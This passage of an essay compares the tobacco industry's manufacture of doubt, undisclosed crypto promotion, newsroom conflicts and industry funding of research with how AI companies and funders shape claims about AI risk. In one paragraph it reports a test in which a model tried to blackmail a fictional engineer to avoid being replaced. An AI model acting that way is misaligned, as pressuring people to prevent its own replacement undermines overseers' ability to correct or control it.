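As research continued, the industry kept asking for more proof. The Frank Statement said that the statistics against smoking "could apply with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered this argument in 1959. They showed that if smoking were harmless and some other factor caused smokers to get lung cancer nine times as often as nonsmokers, that factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as nonsmokers. If one nonsmoker in ten had it, at least nine smokers in ten would have to have it too. A factor present in more than one nonsmoker in nine could not explain a ninefold difference. Critics of the link therefore needed to find a factor very closely associated with smoking, and they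 had no good candidate.

For more than forty years, the tobacco industry kept saying that whether smoking caused disease was an open question. It did not need to propose another cause, because no study can meet a demand for more proof if the person making it never says how much would be enough. A senior Philip Morris executive later said this gave smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

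To spread these doubts to the public, the industry relied on journalists' habit of quoting both sides. Whenever the research committee issued a press release, Hill & Knowlton's staff followed up with personal calls. According to Tobacco in Australia's *Media tactics*, they urged reporters to be skeptical of statistical studies and offered them a long list of independent skeptics to consult, so that their stories would be balanced. Suppose that 95 of 100 experts accept the link and five doubt it. A reporter who picks two experts at random will find two who accept it about nine times in ten. A reporter who has the list and wants balance will quote one from each side every time, and readers will think that the experts are evenly split. This can happen even when the reporter follows normal practice and the skeptic is sincere, because only the people who drew up the list need to know its purpose.

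### What the archive can prove

Tobacco company documents became public through theft and lawsuits. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, took copies of the company's documents, and the lawyers Dick Scruggs and Mike Moore passed them to Congress. A sender using the name "Mr. Butts" also sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor and anti-tobacco activist in San Francisco. In July 1995 the medical journal *JAMA* published a series of papers about the documents, including *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) and *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), which looked at how lawyers helped select the science.

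State governments were meanwhile suing over the cost of treating smokers. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states and agreed to make the documents from those cases public. The settlement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the indoor-air center, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts. When the federal government won its own case in 2006, the judge made the companies keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*.

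The federal trial is better evidence than any collection of quotations from the 14 million documents. Anyone who searches that many documents for damaging sentences will find some, but at trial the companies' lawyers could search the same files for documents that pointed the other way. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 witnesses in court, written testimony from 162 and almost 14,000 exhibits. Judge Gladys Kessler concluded that the companies had "knowingly and intentionally engaged in a scheme to defraud smokers". Kessler (2012), in *USA v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, recalled finding that they had known of the scientific consensus on lung cancer by January 1964 at the latest. The appeals court upheld her judgment in nearly every respect. The companies' lawyer told the appeals court that they did not agree with her findings of fact but had not challenged any of them.

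Company documents can prove intent, which other evidence can't. Baum had no private papers to draw on, so he could only guess why Pinker or Zuckerberg played down superintelligence. In the tobacco archive, Tobacco Institute staff privately acknowledge that a court might find them to be making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". British American Tobacco staff describe the aim of an international industry committee as "throwing up a smoke screen".

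Even with such papers, a company's intent is harder to prove than what one of its employees wrote. A company can employ a chemist who knows that the product is dangerous and a press officer who doesn't. The appeals judges doubted that a court could establish a company's intent to defraud by adding up what different employees knew. They did not have to decide the point, because Kessler had relied on chief executives and heads of research, who could be expected to know both the company's findings and its public position. The government also lost on one charge, because Kessler found it had not proved that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less harmful cigarettes.

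The evidence about the first years is more mixed. The government showed that the companies had documented many carcinogens in smoke by the time of the Frank Statement. The companies' lawyers replied that the pledges were sincere in 1954 and that the companies had kept them. The economic historians Forster, Bowden and colleagues examined how the research committee reviewed the published studies of tobacco and health between 1954 and 1964, and judged the work "reasonably comprehensive, responsive, and unbiased". Their finding is a partial defense of the committee's staff, but it does not help the companies much, since they would have learned from an accurate review that the evidence was mounting.

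The archive is also incomplete. Kessler found that the companies had destroyed documents to protect themselves in court. Even the candid documents that survived don't show how many people kept smoking because of the campaign, so researchers need surveys and sales figures to work that out.

### Paid praise in crypto

Crypto promoters have more to hide about their pay than about the product. In June 2021 the reality television star Kim Kardashian told her more than 200 million Instagram followers about a token called EMAX. EthereumMax, the company behind it, had paid her $250,000. In October 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged her with failing to disclose the payment. She settled for $1.26 million without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed not to promote any crypto securities for three years.

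Kardashian's post included the tag "#ad" at the end of a row of hashtags, but US law requires anyone paid to promote a security to disclose the source and amount of the payment. Readers who saw the tag could guess that someone had paid her, but not that it was the token's own seller or that the fee was a quarter of a million dollars. The SEC had to show only that she was paid and left out these details, not what she thought of the token or whether she had thought about it at all. Such cases are therefore much easier to win than the one against the tobacco companies, but the SEC's case did not establish that she had lied.

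Leaks suggest that undisclosed paid promotion is common in crypto. In September 2025 the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT published a price list, with payment addresses, for more than 200 crypto influencers whom one project had approached for a promotion. By his count more than 160 of them had accepted, and fewer than five had marked their posts as advertising. This is one person's count from one campaign, so the rate may be different elsewhere. Most of the posts looked like ordinary enthusiasm, so nobody could have worked out these figures from the posts alone.

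In *Crypto-influencers* (2024), Kenneth Merkley, Joseph Pacelli and colleagues collected about 36,000 tweets in which 180 prominent accounts discussed more than 1,600 crypto assets over two years. Prices tended to rise just after a tweet and then fall significantly over the following weeks. The pattern was strongest for small tokens and for influencers who described themselves as experts. Someone who already held the token could sell while the price was up, while followers who bought at that point and held on tended to lose money.

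The result shows that the influencers' followers were listening to them and, on average, lost money as a result. It does not show that the influencers set out to cheat anyone, because the researchers could not see who had been paid or who was selling. An unpaid enthusiast with many followers could move the price of a small token in the same way.

### Crypto's news sites and its largest forum

Money also reached people who reported on the industry. In December 2022 Axios reported that Michael McCaffrey, the chief executive of the crypto news site The Block, had taken $43 million in loans from Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, had collapsed a month earlier, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. McCaffrey spent $16 million of the loans on property in the Bahamas and the rest on buying out the site's other investors and running the site.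 He resigned, and his successor said that nobody else at the company had known about the loans and that there was no sign McCaffrey had tried to influence the coverage.

That may well be true, and we can learn little from a secret tie about what readers saw. The Block covered FTX throughout the loan period. To find out whether the money affected that coverage, someone would have to compare it with coverage by similar sites that had no such loans. The loans were a conflict of interest, and hiding them deprived readers of a reason to be careful.

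The interference itself became public at CoinDesk, a larger rival. In 2023 the SEC sued the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun, accusing him of fraud and of paying celebrities to promote his tokens without disclosure. In late 2024 Sun paid $6.2 million for Maurizio Cattelan's artwork of a banana taped to a wall, then ate the banana. CoinDesk published an unflattering article about him. His representatives complained to CoinDesk's owner, the crypto exchange company Bullish, and the article disappeared from the site. Within weeks the editor in chief and two senior colleagues had lost their jobs.

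CoinDesk's earlier history shows that owners don't always get their way. In November 2022, when Digital Currency Group owned the site, CoinDesk published the report on Alameda's balance sheet that set off the collapse of FTX. The collapse helped to bankrupt Genesis, a lending firm that Digital Currency Group also owned. The story stayed up despite the great damage to CoinDesk's owner. The two episodes suggest that an owner's financial stake matters most when the owner is willing to use its power over the newsroom, and outsiders usually can't know that in advance.

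A 2015 dispute on the forum r/Bitcoin had less to do with money. Bitcoin's network groups payments into blocks, about one every ten minutes, and at that time a block could hold at most one megabyte. At about 250 bytes per payment, a block has room for 4,000 payments, or fewer than seven a second worldwide. Two developers, Gavin Andresen and Mike Hearn, wanted to raise the limit. In August 2015 they released Bitcoin XT, a version of the software that would allow eight-megabyte blocks once 75 percent of recent blocks signaled support. Their opponents feared that bigger blocks would make the software too expensive for ordinary people to run and leave Bitcoin in the hands of a few large companies.

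The forum's lead moderator, known as Theymos, decided that posts promoting XT were off topic because XT could split off into a separate currency and so was not Bitcoin. Moderators removed the posts. When users protested, he wrote that if 90 percent of them found the policy intolerable, he wanted those 90 percent to leave. Many moved to another forum, r/btc, where the opposite view came to dominate.

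Financial stakes do little to explain this. People on both sides owned bitcoin and wanted its price to rise, and several large Bitcoin companies publicly backed bigger blocks, so the moderators were opposing companies with much of the industry's money. The moderators had power because they controlled the place where newcomers went to learn about Bitcoin. A newcomer who read only r/Bitcoin that autumn would have seen little support for XT and could easily have assumed that few people wanted it. XT never came near 75 percent, but many leading developers also opposed it on technical grounds, so nobody can say how much the removals contributed to its failure.

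### How Fairshake counts its wins

Fairshake is a network of super PACs funded mostly by the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's founders also fund a super PAC network that opposes strict AI rules. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was skeptical of crypto. Brown lost, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". It also spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, on advertisements that never mentioned crypto. Afterward it claimed to have backed the winner in 91 percent of its races.

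In 2026 a spokesman gave a similar figure, 86 wins in 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. On those numbers, it could have lost every competitive race and still reported an 80 percent success rate. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. In Ohio the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

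White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Small sums in safe races reward friendly politicians and raise the win rate. A high win rate is useful because much of the industry's influence comes from lawmakers' fear of what it could do to them, and "92 percent" is more frightening than "10 out of 18". Even the 10 wins are hard to interpret, since coin tosses would have produced about nine. The PACs did better in the primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto groups spent on competitive contests and runoffs backed winners. Advertising may count for more in primaries because fewer people vote and the candidates are less well known, but a group that chooses strong candidates will also win often without changing any votes.

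### How well the comparisons fit AI

Doubt about an AI catastrophe is far easier to defend than doubt about the danger of cigarettes was by 1964, because doctors could count the smokers who died of lung cancer and the AI catastrophe has not happened. The tobacco record is still a reason to ask an AI executive who wants more evidence how much would be enough, since the cigarette companies were calling the danger of smoking an open question even after forty years of studies.

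The greater difference is that some AI companies publicize the danger themselves. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that their products might cause a catastrophe, which no cigarette maker did in 1954. The cigarette makers also agreed from the start not to compete on safety, whereas Anthropic does, to the annoyance of some investors and rivals. A united front is hard to keep when one large company expects to gain by leaving it. The tobacco companies' united front began to break when the Liggett Group, a smaller manufacturer, admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer and cooperated with the government.

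The tobacco comparison works better for harms that AI products may be doing to their users now than for risks from superintelligence. If a chatbot makes some teenagers more depressed, researchers can measure it, lawyers can sue over it, and the company has the same reason Philip Morris had to call the science unsettled. Anyone who looks only at how companies talk about superintelligence will miss this, because a company can be alarmed about the far future while being evasive about its current products.

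People remember the Frank Statement as a denial, but it was also a pledge of responsible conduct and independent research, and AI companies make similar pledges. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document from a large British-based tobacco company that shows how an industry can use such pledges. The tobacco industry knew that its voluntary agreements with governments did not work, but promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with officials.

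This does not show that AI companies' voluntary commitments are equally empty. One test is whether a company funds research that could embarrass it, and whether it publishes the results when they do. The tobacco committee failed this test, according to its own lawyers. AI companies pass it at least some of the time. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test to avoid being replaced. Proponents of the marketing theory will answer that a scheming machine sounds powerful, so the report was good publicity. Their theory would have more trouble explaining a company that published strong evidence that its chatbot harms teenagers, because that would be bad publicity.

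Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, also made a few private documents from the AI industry public. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. He said roughly the same in public, which is slight evidence against the theory that the warnings were only for show. But Altman hoped to interest Musk in the project, and Musk was known to fear AI, so the email is less revealing than a memo between colleagues would be.

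Another email shows a gap between private and public statements like the many in the tobacco archive, though on a different subject. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". At the time, OpenAI was telling the public that it would share its research for everyone's benefit. However, these few emails come from one lawsuit, and the parties chose which ones to put forward, so they are a less complete record than the tobacco archive.

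Crypto is closer to AI than tobacco is in one respect: the loudest optimists in both industries often own what they praise. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is far larger than any influencer's fee. But a token is worth only what the next buyer will pay, so a promoter gains as soon as people believe the claim and can sell before they stop believing it. An AI company has to sell a product, and customers find out fairly quickly whether it can write code. Its employees usually have to wait for permission to sell their shares, so their gains depend on how the company does over years. This difference will shrink as more AI companies list on the stock market, where shareholders can sell whenever the news is good.

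Researchers can also check a crypto promoter's claims within a month, because every token has a price. Nobody can check a claim about extinction that way, whether the speaker warns of it or dismisses it. Paid speech about AI is also harder to detect. The SEC could charge Kardashian because a statute requires people to disclose what they receive for promoting a security. US law has no general rule like that for people paid to say that AI is safe or deadly, so long as they aren't selling anything.

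Disclosure matters even when the money comes from the same person. While Bankman-Fried was secretly lending to the head of The Block, he also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and his foundation's Future Fund paid for work on AI safety. He announced the grants, so critics who thought his money had shaped the work could discount it. Readers of The Block could not do the same with its coverage until the loans became public.

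## Comparisons of funded and independent research

The tobacco archive shows what cigarette companies wanted from the scientists they paid. To find out whether the companies got it, researchers have to read the papers and tally their conclusions. They are usually looking for a funding effect, the tendency of sponsored research to favor the sponsor more often than independent research does.

### Reviews of passive smoking

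In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published an analysis of 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on whether secondhand smoke harms nonsmokers. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), 31 of the reviews had authors with links to the tobacco industry, and 29 of those (94 percent) concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful. Of the other 75 reviews, 10 (13 percent) reached that conclusion.

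Barnes and Bero summarized the gap as an odds ratio of 88.4. The odds are the number of reviews that found no harm divided by the number that found harm. They were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for authors with industry links and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for the rest, a ratio of about 94. The published figure is a little lower because Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, subject and year, and for whether it was peer-reviewed. The BMJ misread the ratio when it reported that linked authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. Linked authors found no harm in 94 percent of their reviews, about seven times the 13 percent for the rest.

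The ratio is also imprecise, because only two linked reviews found harm. If one of them had not, the unadjusted ratio would have been 195 instead of 94. Barnes and Bero's own range was 16.4 to 476.5, and even 16.4 is a very large difference.

Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that a link to the industry was the only thing that predicted a review's conclusion. The researchers had also expected the reviews that found no harm to be of poorer quality. Their estimate of quality's effect was so uncertain, with an odds ratio from below 0.1 to 67.5, that quality could still have mattered a good deal.

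The count doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's mind or went to people who already doubted the danger. Some of the tobacco industry's funding choices are on record, though. An advisory board of scientists vetted some of the grants from its Center for Indoor Air Research, and 70 percent of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives approved other grants themselves, and almost two-thirds of those projects concerned secondhand smoke, but most measured how much of it people breathed rather than what it did to them.

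Bero also had funders with a cause. She acknowledges grants from the American Cancer Society and a California program on tobacco-related disease. Anyone who suspects that these grants affected the 1998 count can read the 106 articles and count again.

Medical researchers have since made many such comparisons. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared sponsored and independent studies of drugs and medical devices. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would do so.

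A company would honestly get more favorable results if it tested only drugs it had good reason to believe in, but that can't be the whole explanation. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often than those of independent studies did. Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, so an editor relying on those checks would not have caught the problem.

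A choice of statistical threshold that looks harmless on its own can still bias a body of research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes an example at Meta. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted any result that chance alone would produce less than 10 percent of the time. Researchers who worked with Meta on the 2020 election used a stricter rule, which adjusts for the number of outcomes tested. They found a 2.6 percent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform, a result that chance alone would produce only 1.5 percent of the time. This was not significant under their rule, but it would have been under the looser one. The election researchers followed good practice, but a reader who compares the two findings will think the evidence for benefits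 is stronger than the evidence for political effects, when part of the difference comes from the rules.

### The leading papers on social media

Three months after that essay, the same group released *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which examined 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals, with 1,210 authors in all. It looked for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, employment or collaboration that a journal's rules would require an author to disclose. The rules cover the previous three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

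Industry ties were visible in 20 percent of the papers, in the authors' affiliations, declarations of interest or acknowledgments. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched public records of grants, jobs and past publications, they found ties for 49 percent. Of the 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests, 42 percent, or about 95, had a tie.

The definition of a tie is broad enough to include past collaboration, which was the most common kind. A scientist who had written a paper with a Microsoft employee two years earlier would count as tied even if the new paper was about Twitter. An author who thinks of a competing interest as money might innocently leave that out. This was probably not the usual reason for not declaring a tie, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues found much the same mixture of ties among the declared and the undeclared. Otherwise, the undeclared ties would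 have been mostly collaborations and the declared ones mostly grants and jobs.

The researchers probably missed many ties to companies. For the journals' academic editors whose résumés they could check, the public data included only 14 percent of the years of company funding listed. They could not see gifts, shares or consulting work at all.

Of the 80 academics who edited papers in the sample, 34 percent had at least one industry tie, compared with 21 percent of the authors. Editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and the published articles disclosed none of those ties. In 11 percent of the papers these editors handled, the authors included a recent or current co-author of the editor, which journals expect editors to avoid. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no editor without industry ties who had handled a co-author's paper in this way. After adding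 an estimate for anonymous reviewers, they concluded that only about one paper in five had no industry tie at any stage. That estimate is their least certain figure, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 who had agreed to be named.

Company support was also concentrated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had received funding from a company or worked with its staff, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the total. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a company tie.

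Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others. Scientists, policy documents and Wikipedia cited them more often, and they got more coverage in the news and on social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell why. Tied researchers may have had data that nobody else could get, the companies may have publicized the work, or the researchers' papers may attract notice anyway.

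Team size might also explain some of the extra attention that papers with company ties get. If 21 percent of authors have a company tie and ties fall at random, a paper with two authors has a 38 percent chance of including a tied one, and a paper with ten has a 91 percent chance. Large teams also tend to get more citations, partly because more people know the work.

The comparison of subjects bears more directly on which claims get heard. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five groups according to the sources they cited. Ties were about as common in research on mental health, political behavior and social network analysis as in the whole sample. They were more common than expected in research on misinformation, much of which consisted of experiments on why people share false headlines. They were rare in research on platform dynamics, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought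 most likely to reveal harms from the platforms themselves. This fits a worry that companies prefer research that attributes problems to users' choices rather than to the product.

But it isn't proof, because much of the work on platform dynamics concerned the structure of networks, which researchers can often study with mathematical models and without a company's help. Experiments with headlines may suit collaboration better. The misinformation papers also received half as many citations each as the papers on platform dynamics, which is evidence against the idea that company ties bring every paper more scholarly attention. But there were nearly twice as many misinformation papers, so the two subjects received similar numbers of citations overall, and misinformation got considerably more public attention in total. If company money mattered here, it may have worked mainly by increasing the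 number of papers on misinformation.

Unlike Barnes and Bero, Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not compare the conclusions of tied and untied papers in their study of social media research. They have a reputational stake in the result because they had already written that the industry was manipulating research. They also declare some small ties, including conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta. They are not releasing their data because readers could identify the individuals in it, so anyone who wants to check the 49 percent figure will have to collect the records again.

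### Technology companies and AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the technology industry with the tobacco industry. As Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the Abdallas asked readers to imagine 10,000 health researchers discussing the harm from smoking at a conference that tobacco companies had largely paid for. This alluded to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Abdallas also found that the large majority of the academic computer scientists they examined had at some time taken money from a big technology company or worked for one.

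The comparison between tobacco and technology funding was useful as a warning, but the two cases differ. Cigarette makers had little reason to pay lung specialists except to influence what the public believed about smoking. Technology companies need computer scientists to build their products, and a professor who took a Google award for making databases faster may have no view on AI risk. So many computer scientists have industry ties that a funding effect is also harder to measure. Barnes and Bero could compare 31 reviews linked to the tobacco industry with 75 that were not. A similar study of computer science would have few professors without ties, and they might be unusual in other ways.

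In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders thanked in each paper, rather than by the authors' careers. Although the title refers to Big Tech, they counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as a company. Papers with company money had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with only public or nonprofit money and 10 for those that named no funder. The share of papers with company money rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, when the data end.

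They put more weight on another measure, by which 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of publicly funded papers and 2 percent of the third group. They calculated each percentage by dividing the group's h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers from the last five years have at least *h* citations each, by the number of papers in the group. The company-funded group had an index of 570 and 4,801 papers, which gives 12 percent. This measure favors small groups. If every company-funded paper were duplicated, along with its citation count, the group would be twice as large and no better or worse, but its index would not double, because that would take 1,140 papers with at least 1,140 citations each. The percentage would therefore fall. The publicly funded group had 25,190 papers, so some of the gap between 12 and 4 percent comes from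 its larger size.

The medians don't have this defect, and a twofold difference is substantial. Still, the type of funding explains little about how often any particular paper is cited. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and interpret this as funding accounting for 13.3 percent of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8 percent.

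They also warn that company-funded research is becoming insular, because it cites other company-funded work more than average. By their own measure, however, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each had an even stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group.

Most of these papers are about tasks such as recognizing images or translating text rather than AI risk, and all of them predate the boom that followed ChatGPT. They are evidence that companies fund much of the most visible AI research, but not that this funding makes AI look safer than it is.

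Casper and colleagues come closer to that question with a single case. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with seventeen authors, argued that strict AI rules should have to meet a "high evidentiary standard". Five authors had company positions that the article did not mention. One was the vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies such as World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and were writing in a personal capacity, but it did not name the people or the companies.

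Casper and colleagues disagree with the article's main argument, so they had a reason to look closely at who had signed it. Omitting the positions was still a real failure, because the companies could gain from a delay in regulation and a legislator might not have known about the positions. But the omission isn't evidence that the positions shaped the argument, since twelve co-authors for whom Casper and colleagues report no such ties signed the same text. The case against the article is a separate point, that officials who wait for strong evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything may never get that evidence.

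### Grants from donors who fear AI

Coefficient Giving, a large funder of alignment research, should face the same scrutiny, but the methods above mostly don't capture its funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted ties to four technology companies, so they would treat a scientist funded entirely by Coefficient Giving as independent. Gnewuch and Ruas would presumably group the same scientist with recipients of government grants. Neither team compared the conclusions of Coefficient Giving's grantees with those of other researchers, so their results don't show whether philanthropic funding is associated with greater alarm about AI.

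Bero notes that public health groups tend to describe risks in ways that emphasize harm, while companies tend to minimize it. Research that finds harm can also have funders with a financial interest in the result. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a study of reviews on whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight, found that 18 of 22 reviews by authors with financial conflicts favored the sweeteners. Competitors of the sweetener makers had funded the other four.

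Coefficient Giving doesn't sell a rival product and earns nothing if AI turns out to be dangerous. But the reputations of its staff and grantees depend on the danger being real. It could also bias the research without pressuring anyone, through the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner modeled.

Repeating Barnes and Bero's count for AI safety would require a carefully chosen question. If the question were whether misaligned AI is a serious problem, nearly every Coefficient Giving grantee would say yes, and the odds ratio might be close to 88. That would not show that the funding influenced them, since nearly everyone who studies earthquake-proof buildings thinks earthquakes are dangerous, whoever pays. A better question would be one on which specialists in the same subject disagree, such as whether a particular experiment shows that a model deceived its testers, or how well a proposed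 safety technique works. The count could then compare grantees with researchers on government grants and with researchers paid by AI companies, which also fund safety research.

The same disclosure standard should also apply to both sides. If legislators should know that a plea for more evidence was written partly by founders of AI companies, they should also know that a plea for strict rules was written partly by people who depend on Coefficient Giving, which also helps fund the political campaign for such rules. Grants usually appear in a paper's acknowledgments, but a legislator who sees the donor's name there may not know what the donor wants.

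### Why funded work might deserve more attention

Researchers funded by companies may do better work because they have better tools. Only a platform can run an experiment on all its users, and few universities can afford the computers that train large AI models. Gnewuch and Ruas mention PyTorch, a free software library that Meta created and that a great many AI researchers use and therefore cite. Those citations are well earned. But when only the company has the data that make the research better, it also decides which researchers may study them.

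Companies may also seek out people who are already prominent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether researchers became prominent before or after forming ties to companies. If Google gives its awards to the most cited professors in a field, its grantees will be cited more than their peers even if the awards have no effect. Something similar seems to happen with public money. The median paper with public or nonprofit funding had more than four times as many citations as the median paper that named no funder, a wider gap than the one between company and public funding. Agencies pick strong applicants, and funding also lets teams do more.

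These replies explain attention better than they explain conclusions. A better computer or a more famous author might bring a study more readers, but neither would explain why the conclusions of sponsored drug studies match their own results less closely than those of independent studies do. The replies also don't excuse the missing disclosures, since researchers whose work deserves its attention can disclose their ties as easily as anyone else.

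### How to separate the explanations

A lottery would be the cleanest way to find out whether money changes what researchers conclude. If Google, or Coefficient Giving, judged 400 applicants good enough to fund but had money for only 200, it could draw lots. The winners and losers would be alike on average in talent, fame and prior opinions, so a reliable difference in their later conclusions would have to come from the grant. Suppose half of the losers' studies favored the funder's view. If the grant had an effect as large as the one Cochrane found for drug results, about 64 percent of the winners' studies would favor it. With one study from each person, 400 applicants would be just enough for about an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

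A funder that won't award grants by lottery could release its rankings, so that outsiders could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Without a funder's help, researchers can still follow people before and after their first grant, but they should compare them with similar people who never got one. If the grantees' median citations rose from 40 to 80 while the others' rose from 40 to 60, we should credit the grant with at most 20 of the 40 additional citations.

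Comparisons based on lotteries or near misses don't measure selection, because everyone in them has passed the funder's judgment or come close. To measure selection, researchers would have to compare the earlier papers of successful applicants with those of everyone the funder turned down. If a company mostly rejected people who had criticized its products, or Coefficient Giving mostly rejected people who doubted that alignment is hard, the difference would appear in papers written before the funding decision.

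In all these designs, the people who judge each paper's conclusion should not know who paid for it. Even so, they would miss results that a sponsor had altered or withheld. In the 1990s a tobacco industry consultant published a study of Japanese couples that supported the industry's criticism of research on passive smoking. He acknowledged money from tobacco companies but not that their law firm had managed the project. One of the Japanese investigators, who had not known about the publication, still had the original data. He showed that the consultant had left out data that did not support the argument, and that including them changed the conclusion.

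## News coverage and the money behind newsrooms

Most people who learn about AI research do so through the news, so reporters and editors decide which findings and claims reach them. Since 2018, researchers have counted whom reporters quote and which subjects they cover. Companies are the most quoted group in nearly every count of sources, but the counts show less clearly which claims about risk the public heard.

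### Whom reporters quote

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. It reported that most of the articles started from an industry concern and that many amplified companies' claims about AI's value. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones more about ethics and discrimination. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, and universities about 17 percent.

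Even the academics mentioned in news coverage often had company ties. The Reuters Institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16 percent with an industry affiliation got 64.8 percent of the mentions but only 18.3 percent of the academic citations. Per person, they got more than nine times as many mentions as the other specialists but only slightly more citations. A statistical model that allowed for citations, field, gender and length of career put the gap in mentions at about 35 times in Britain and 21 times in the United States, but the researchers warn that the model is very uncertain.

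Twelve people got 64.1 percent of all the mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties. More than half of the 300 had no mentions.

The researchers could not tell whether scholars' ties to companies brought them the attention. Companies have press offices that many universities can't match, and one British technology journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But companies had also been hiring academics who were already prominent. A tabloid reporter admitted reusing quotations from other outlets' articles and from press releases, so a scholar who appears in one story can soon appear in several.

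Nielsen cites a research team in Canada that found a similar pattern there, with AI coverage that was mostly business news and included very few critical voices. He also cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and her colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive evaluations of AI. Most of this research predates the boom in coverage that followed ChatGPT.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024 for a project called the New Protagonist Network. Commercial technology workers made up 67 percent of the people quoted in the articles and 61 percent of those mentioned, while 3.5 percent of those mentioned came from civil society organizations. Reporters tended to call industry people "experts" and to cast academics and nonprofit leaders as skeptics or contrarians.

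Industry's share did not necessarily double between 2018 and 2024, because the British researchers looked at different outlets and counted sources rather than people quoted. A newspaper's choice of stories also affects whom it quotes, even if its reporters treat every story fairly. Suppose a reporter covering a company's announcement quotes two industry people and one outsider, and a reporter on any other AI story quotes one industry person and two outsiders. If 60 of 100 stories are about announcements, industry people make up 160 of the 300 people quoted, or 53 percent. If only 20 are, industry people make up 120, or 40 percent.

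Habit and convenience are more likely explanations for the Times figure than money. The newspaper had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late December 2023, so it had a financial stake in seeing two leading AI companies lose, yet its reporters still mostly quoted the industry.

None of these researchers sorted people by what they said about risk. If the Times had quoted an Anthropic executive warning of catastrophe and a Meta executive dismissing it, each would have added one to the industry's total. To learn which claims reach readers, researchers would have to classify every quotation by both the speaker's employer and the claim.

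### Which dangers the news covers

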